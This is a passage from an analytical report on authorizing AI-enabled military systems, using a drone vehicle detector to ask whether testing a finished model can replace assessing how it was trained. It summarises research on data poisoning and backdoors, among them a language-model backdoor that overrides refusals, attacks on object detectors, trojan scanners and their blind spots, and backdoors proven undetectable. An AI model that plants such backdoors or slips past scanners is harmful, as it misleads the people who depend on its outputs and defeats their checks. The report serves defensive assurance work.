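The Army has since tightened its checks. *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (Axios, 2026) reports that the platform now has more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Joe Welch, who oversees the modernization, said every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before joining the platform. In recent testing, monitoring tools detected odd behavior in one application and automatically isolated it. These checks address Chiulli's complaint about hosted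 software, but they would not reveal false labels. In October the Army agreed to expand the system. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that I Corps will be the first of the additional units to receive it.

### The case for inheritance

One argument for inheritance is that it saves the assessor time. The assessor in Carroll's drone swarm story gets two weeks at most, and testing 350 controls in that time would mean testing 35 each working day. If the platform fully covered 230 of them, as in the earlier example, the assessor would have to test only 12 a day and would have more time to interview the engineers and perhaps ask about labels. If a program refused all inheritance, its assessor would spend most of the visit on fences and firewalls that someone else had inspected, and would probably examine the training data less.

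Specialists are also likely to do the shared work better. A drone's program office building its first log-in service would have less experience than a large provider that does this work every day. Carroll points out that some commercial companies run more advanced security than the government does because they are constantly under attack.

The department responds to these gaps by saying that inheritance was never supposed to be automatic. Reciprocity, its policy of reusing assessments between organizations, is "not a passive acceptance" of someone else's work, according to the playbook. The receiving official has to examine the security plan, the assessment and risk reports, the list of unfixed weaknesses and the earlier authorization decision, and consider whether they suit the new use. Any difference in configuration requires new tests. The department also rejects signing an authorization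 without looking at the evidence, which is roughly the practice the Inspector General's auditors had found the year before.

For complicated systems, including weapons, the playbook suggests a committee of all the officials involved, which can include the testing community. This would suit the example drone because the laboratory's official, the weapon's official and the test center could discuss the detector during the assessment, and someone might connect a poor score on one truck with the contractor who had labelled it. The committee would not need to move the boundary, but the officials would need time to attend.

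In the Department of Defense's *Resolving Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Reciprocity Issues* (2024), the deputy secretary told officials to reuse tests and assessments "except when the cybersecurity risk is too great". Officials who cannot agree take the dispute first to their own organizations' chief information officers and then to the department's. A weapon's official who distrusted the laboratory's assessment could therefore refuse it, but would have to defend the refusal to senior people who want faster deliveries. Under the playbook, a senior security officer must also endorse any request for documents outside the original package, which would almost certainly not contain a record of label changes.

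Many officials already refuse to rely on one another's assessments. Carroll found that reciprocity often fails because officials want different controls, cannot find or open each other's packages, and gain nothing by accepting them. Programs then start again and upload the same documents by hand. Yet the five officials trusted their cloud providers without reading the reports, probably because a FedRAMP authorization is familiar and easy to cite, while an unfamiliar package from another service takes weeks to read. If so, how much officials rely on an assessment may have little to do with how well it fits the weapon.

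Carroll would go further than current policy and make reliance automatic for certain classes of system. A valid ATO from any military or intelligence official would let the whole department field a system that met a published list of critical controls. AI agents would continually attack the system to find weaknesses. Nuclear command systems, next-generation fighters and nuclear submarines would be exempt, but Carroll's own example of a covered system is a drone swarm. Under this rule, an Army official who received the example drone from the Air Force could not hold it back to ask who had checked the labels, unless the department had put a label check on the list.

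## Whether testing a finished model can replace assessing how it was made

An official who cannot find out who checked the labels can still ask the test center to test the detector. If tests of the delivered model reliably exposed tampering, it would matter much less that the training cluster and the labelling contractor are outside the weapon's authorization boundary. The official could read the test results, authorize the host system and leave the development systems to their owners.

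There is a good case for relying on tests. A test measures what the detector does, whatever the cause, so it can catch an honest labelling mistake as well as one that a labeller was bribed to make. It also works on the pretrained public model, which comes with no contract or records, and it does not depend on a supplier telling the truth.

The main argument against replacing an assessment of development with testing is that a model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a particular mark painted on a vehicle. On other inputs the model behaves normally. A test center that doesn't know the mark will almost certainly have no pictures of it, so running more test images would not help reveal the backdoor. Testing can replace an assessment of development only if such backdoors are hard to plant, or if testers have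 a better way to find them than running ordinary images.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make models with the most data the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

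At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, which is closer to what the example drone's laboratory does. In those tests, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and its success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

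Gibberish is a crude effect, and results from a text model may not apply to a vehicle detector. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the team continued training the model on clean text. An attacker therefore can't count on a backdoor surviving months of retraining.

But if the pattern did carry over to images, checking the labels would not help much either. Suppose 250 of the 300,000 images in a batch carry a trigger. A government team that rechecked 300 images at random would have about a 78 percent chance of missing all 250.

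### Image classifiers and object detectors

Results for images are more mixed. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses mathematically how an attacker who poisons fewer images needs a stronger, more visible trigger. With a hundredth as many poisoned images, the trigger must be ten times as strong if the model's internal features are fixed, but only about three times as strong if the model learns its features from the data, as modern networks do.

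They also found that the loss of accuracy on clean images grows with the square of the poisoned share. If an attacker poisons one image in a thousand, the loss is on the order of one in a million, which no practical test set could measure. The exact results apply to a very simple model with idealized data, but the authors confirmed the main pattern on three standard collections of small pictures, which are much easier material than drone video.

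Object detectors have to locate objects as well as name them, and they seem harder to poison through data alone. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tried to make three detectors miss marked objects. They compared existing attacks, which alter only the training data, with their own, which assumes that the attacker also controls the training process. The accuracy score in the table is a standard measure, out of 100, of how well a detector finds and names objects.

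| Detector | Accuracy with no backdoor | Accuracy after an attack that controls training | Marked objects that vanished when the attacker controlled training | Marked objects that vanished when the attacker altered only data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 39.2 | 38.0 | 97% | 29–55%, depending on the attack |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.0 | 36.1 | 98% | 38–62% |
| DINO | 50.4 | 44.4 | 98% | 32–98% |

A drop of about one point, as in FCOS and Faster R-CNN, could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation between training runs. The six-point drop in DINO would worry anyone who could compare the model with an untampered version, but a laboratory whose cluster an attacker had controlled from the start would have no such version.

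An attacker who altered only the data could nearly always make the detector give a marked object the wrong name, but the detector also still reported the correct name for 45 to 76 percent of the marked objects. In those cases, the example drone's operator would see two labels on one truck, which is at least a reason to look again. When the attacker controlled training, the correct name remained on only 2 to 3 percent.

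The study closest to the example drone is *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organization TNO. The researchers collected pictures of military vehicles and poisoned a detector with visible patches of a kind an enemy could print and stick on a tank. The attack worked only when they poisoned a substantial portion of the data, and they question how practical it would be. They also warn that their dataset is small and call for larger military ones.

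These results are somewhat at odds with the finding about 250 documents. The task, the size of the dataset or the particular attack may explain the difference, but nobody has yet run the large experiment on military images that would settle it. The evidence so far suggests that a labeller would struggle to plant a reliable backdoor in a vehicle detector, while someone who controls the training cluster would not.

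### What an ordinary accuracy test can catch

A bribed labeller can sabotage a detector without a backdoor. In the earlier example, the employee marks one kind of truck as civilian, and the detector does badly on that truck every time. Liezenga and colleagues expect thorough evaluation to expose a detector that fails completely on one type of object.

A partial failure is easier to miss, and whether the testers notice it depends on how they report their results. Suppose the test center tests the detector on pictures of 5,000 vehicles, of which 50 are the truck in question. If the detector recognizes 70 percent of those trucks instead of 95 percent, the overall score falls by only a quarter of a percentage point. A table that lists each type of vehicle separately would show 15 missed trucks where the testers expected two or three.

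Even that table is useful only if somebody else labelled the test images. If the same contractor labelled the recorded flights, and the same employee labelled the trucks in them as civilian too, the test would count the detector's wrong answers as right, and a correctly trained detector would score worse than the sabotaged one. The testers cannot discover this from the model. They need to know who labelled the test set, which is part of how the system was developed.

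### Scanning models for hidden triggers

Testers can also search the model for signs of a backdoor. The largest effort to develop scanners for this was TrojAI, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. TrojAI started from the same premise as the official approach, that a buyer often has the finished model but little or no view of the data or computers used to make it. Research teams wrote scanners, and NIST ran them on a mixture of clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen.

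*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives most results as area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect scanner scores 1. Among the scanners that tried to reconstruct the trigger, the best scored 0.91 to 0.93 in the first four rounds on image classifiers, 0.96 and 0.93 in two rounds on object detectors, and 1.00 in a round on language models. In a round on models that sort network traffic, the listed score was only 0.71.

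A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts tested its scanner on 594 object detectors, about half of them backdoored. The scanner judged 94 percent correctly, while scanners adapted from image classification averaged 61 percent. Backdoored models are presumably much rarer in practice, so a larger share of the scanner's alarms would be false. For example, one detector in a hundred might carry a backdoor, and the scanner might be wrong 6 percent of the time on clean and backdoored models alike. Among 1,000 detectors, it would then flag about nine of the ten backdoored ones and 59 clean ones, so about six alarms in seven would be false.

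If the example drone's program replaced its model every month, and each clean version had an independent 6 percent chance of setting off the scanner, its laboratory would have about an even chance of at least one false alarm a year. Staff who had investigated several false alarms might stop taking new ones seriously.

Some false alarms come from shortcuts that clean models learn by accident, such as associating cows with grass. An enemy could exploit such a shortcut much as if someone had planted it. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans. They are worth fixing, but finding one does not show that anyone sabotaged the model.

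The scanners also have blind spots that matter more for a deliberate attack:

- Weak backdoors. Four language-model scanners with perfect scores did worse on a set of models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, most scanners lost very little on weak backdoors, so the problem varies. A mark that hid a truck half the time would still be worth painting on every truck.
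- Unfamiliar models. Scanners that did well in one round of image classification often did poorly on models from the other rounds, although some teams' scanners generalized better as the program went on.
- Unusual triggers. Methods that reconstruct a trigger assume that it is small and consistent, and they can need a lot of computing.

Nearly all of these methods need the model's weights, so a test center could not use them on a sealed commercial product. Many also work better with help from the developers. Reese and colleagues found that backdoors were much easier to find in a fine-tuned model when the scanner could compare it with the original, because the changes stand out. The example drone's detector is a fine-tuned public model, so it would help testers if the laboratory kept an exact copy of the version it started from. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor already in the public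 model.

AutoDetect, Liezenga and colleagues' method, depends even more directly on development because it scans the training images for suspicious patches and does not examine the model. In their tests it outperformed existing methods and ran quickly, but a test center that received only the finished detector could not use it without the training images.

Finding the exact trigger may not always be necessary. One TrojAI method corrects a classifier's internal signals while the classifier runs. On backdoored image classifiers, it cut the attack's success rate to 7 percent and kept 96 percent accuracy on clean images. That would suit an official who controls only the host system. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because some of the backdoor may survive.

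### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Better scanners might close these gaps, but testing has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. Their two main results differ in how much the tester can see.

In one kind of backdoor attack, the tester can only run the model on chosen inputs. The attacker can take any kind of existing model and add a hidden check for a valid digital signature, the same tool that proves who sent a message. The attacker can then slightly change an input so that it carries a valid signature, and the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that the signature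 scheme is secure, but it doesn't cover a tester who can open the model and read how it works.

A backdoored model can be impossible to tell from a clean one even when the tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves this for two simple kinds of network in which one layer consists of random numbers. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. The attacker uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the supposedly random numbers.

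Provenance records would not reveal this attack, because the images would be genuine, the labels right and the scripts unaltered, and every hash would match. To prevent it, someone would have to control the source of the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply them, or that the trainer could prove that they were properly random. Both are checks on the training run, which the weapon's official does not see under the present boundary.

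The theorem establishes that such backdoors can exist, but it does not imply that ordinary vehicle detectors contain them or that scanners are useless against cruder attacks. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the construction that withstands full inspection covers only single-layer networks, and the 2022 work did not test it on any real architecture. The backdoors also rely on small, exact changes to the input. To fool a drone, an enemy would have to control the pixel values its camera records, which Liezenga and colleagues consider unrealistic for well-protected military equipment.

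The fully inspectable case has a further weakness. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that in one of the two constructions the secret key gives the attacker no real advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better. They then build a stronger version for a class of deep networks, in which the key holder has a provable advantage and even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell the backdoored model from a clean one. The key holder can alter an input heavily while the model treats it as nearly the same. The backdoor requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, which a detector fine-tuned from a public model would not normally have.

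Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who works only through the labels of the training data cannot hide a backdoor cryptographically. The attacker's training run uses labelled examples to produce a model that can tell triggered inputs from normal ones, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get the same ability. If the rule behind the trigger were too complicated for the defender to learn, the attacker's model could not have learned it either. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

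The defender in this proof has the weights, the training method and a good set of inputs that set off the trigger. A test center has no such inputs before deployment, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not provide them. The result would be more useful after an incident. If crews brought back pictures of trucks that the drone had missed, the laboratory could try to work out what the trucks had in common, provided it had kept a record of how it trained the detector.

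Theory and experiment therefore both indicate that a labeller has limited means of hiding a backdoor and that someone who controls the training run has much better ones. This is a stronger reason to examine the training cluster than the general worry that development is "outside" the authorization boundary, and it applies whether the weapon's official examines the cluster or relies on the laboratory's official to do so.

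### What weapon testers look at

Department of Defense test guidance does not treat a final test as sufficient. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is for government teams that test systems during development, describes comprehensive testing as "no longer feasible" for many AI components. The reasons include unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, models that people cannot easily interpret, and a complex dependence on the training data. Frequent changes make it even harder to generalize from one test to the next version.

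The department advises involving testers early and keeping them involved. The guidebook covers testing datasets, the models trained on them, and the systems that use those models. It also recommends supplementing physical trials with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system has some property. In the drone example, a test team that followed this advice would visit the laboratory while staff were still choosing images, and could ask who had labelled the test set. But the document is guidance for testers and does not change what the authorizing official must examine.

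Cybersecurity testers instead try to break into a weapon as an enemy would. In 2018, GAO reported that the department's testers had routinely found serious vulnerabilities in weapons under development, often with fairly simple tools. GAO thought the known problems were probably a fraction of the total, since some programs had not been tested and the tests did not reflect the full range of threats. Those findings predate most military use of machine learning. Fewer people are now available to oversee such work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic trials of weapons, to shrink to 46 government staff, roughly half its previous size.

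Adding testers would not automatically extend testing to the training cluster. A team needs the owner's permission to attack a computer, and the program office can give it only for the aircraft and the ground station. The testers would also plan their work from the weapon's security documents, which list the laboratory as a connection. They might try to load a false model through the ground station and report that the signature check stopped them. That plan would not lead them to tamper with a training run or test whether the contractor would notice a labeller changing thousands of answers. Programs do not publish their test plans, so this is an inference from how the boundary works, and some teams may have negotiated wider access.

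Even inside the boundary, separate tests can miss a problem that falls between them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that passes both a penetration test, which looks only for familiar software flaws, and a safety review, which covers only its mechanical parts. Neither team checks whether a deceptive image could make the robot move dangerously. The example is hypothetical, but the authorizing official and the tester divide their duties in a similar way, and each could assume that a poisoned detector was the other's problem.

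### Combining tests with development records

Kapusta and colleagues, who include staff of the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, propose organizing the evidence around claims. A program would state the claims people need to be confident in before they use the system. For each claim, it would write an "assurance case", which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The evidence can range from the origin of the training data to the results of a cybersecurity test, so the tester's report and the laboratory's records would support the same argument.

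One claim about the example drone might be that nobody has deliberately made its detector miss a vehicle. Which evidence is useful depends on how someone might have done it.

| Possible tampering | What tests of the finished detector can show | What development evidence would add |
|---|---|---|
| False labels on one type of truck | A low score for that truck, if the test set contains it and has independent labels | Who labelled the training and test images |
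| A trigger planted through the training images | Little from accuracy tests, and perhaps an alarm from a scanner | The images themselves, so that someone can search them |
| Interference with the training run | Perhaps an alarm from a scanner, but no guarantee | Access logs, reviewed scripts and the source of the random numbers |
| A backdoor in the public starting model | Perhaps an alarm from a scanner | The exact version used, and little else |

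Tests matter more than records for the false labels, because tests are good at exposing a consistent failure, and for the public model, because there is hardly any other evidence. Records matter most for the training run, where the attacker has the best chance of evading a scanner.

A rough calculation shows how evidence from testing a model combines with evidence about how it was made. Suppose an official starts with a 1 in 100 chance that a detector carries a backdoor, and a scanner that is wrong 6 percent of the time finds nothing. The chance falls to about 1 in 1,550. If good control of the cluster had already reduced the starting chance to 1 in 1,000, a clean scan would reduce it to about 1 in 15,700. But if the attacker has chosen a backdoor on which the scanner does no better than guessing, a clean scan doesn't lower the chance at all, and any reduction comes from control of the cluster.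 The starting figures are invented, and nobody has good real ones, but the comparison does not depend on them.

The official could therefore accept a narrow claim on tests alone, for example that the detector recognizes each listed vehicle at least 90 percent of the time in daylight, on images the contractor never handled. A claim that nobody has tampered with the detector needs both test results and evidence of how it was made. Even then, the claim should be only that the testers searched with methods that have known limits and that few people had an opportunity to interfere.

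Keeping such a case up to date would be the harder part for a detector that changes every month. Kapusta and colleagues want each program to write an assurance plan that covers the system's whole life, with repeated checks after it enters service. For the drone, the plan could require the test center to rerun the tests and scans on every version, and the laboratory to supply new records whenever it changed its contractor, public model or cloud provider. The plan would also give the weapon's official a definite rule for when a new model needs a closer look.

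The framework is a proposal, and its templates and worked examples are still to come. It lets developers choose how to assess risk, which makes it adaptable but also easy to satisfy with whatever evidence is easiest to get. A program office can get test results much more easily than a contractor's logs. Unless the official specifically asks for the logs before training begins, the assurance case will probably contain the test results and a paragraph about the data.
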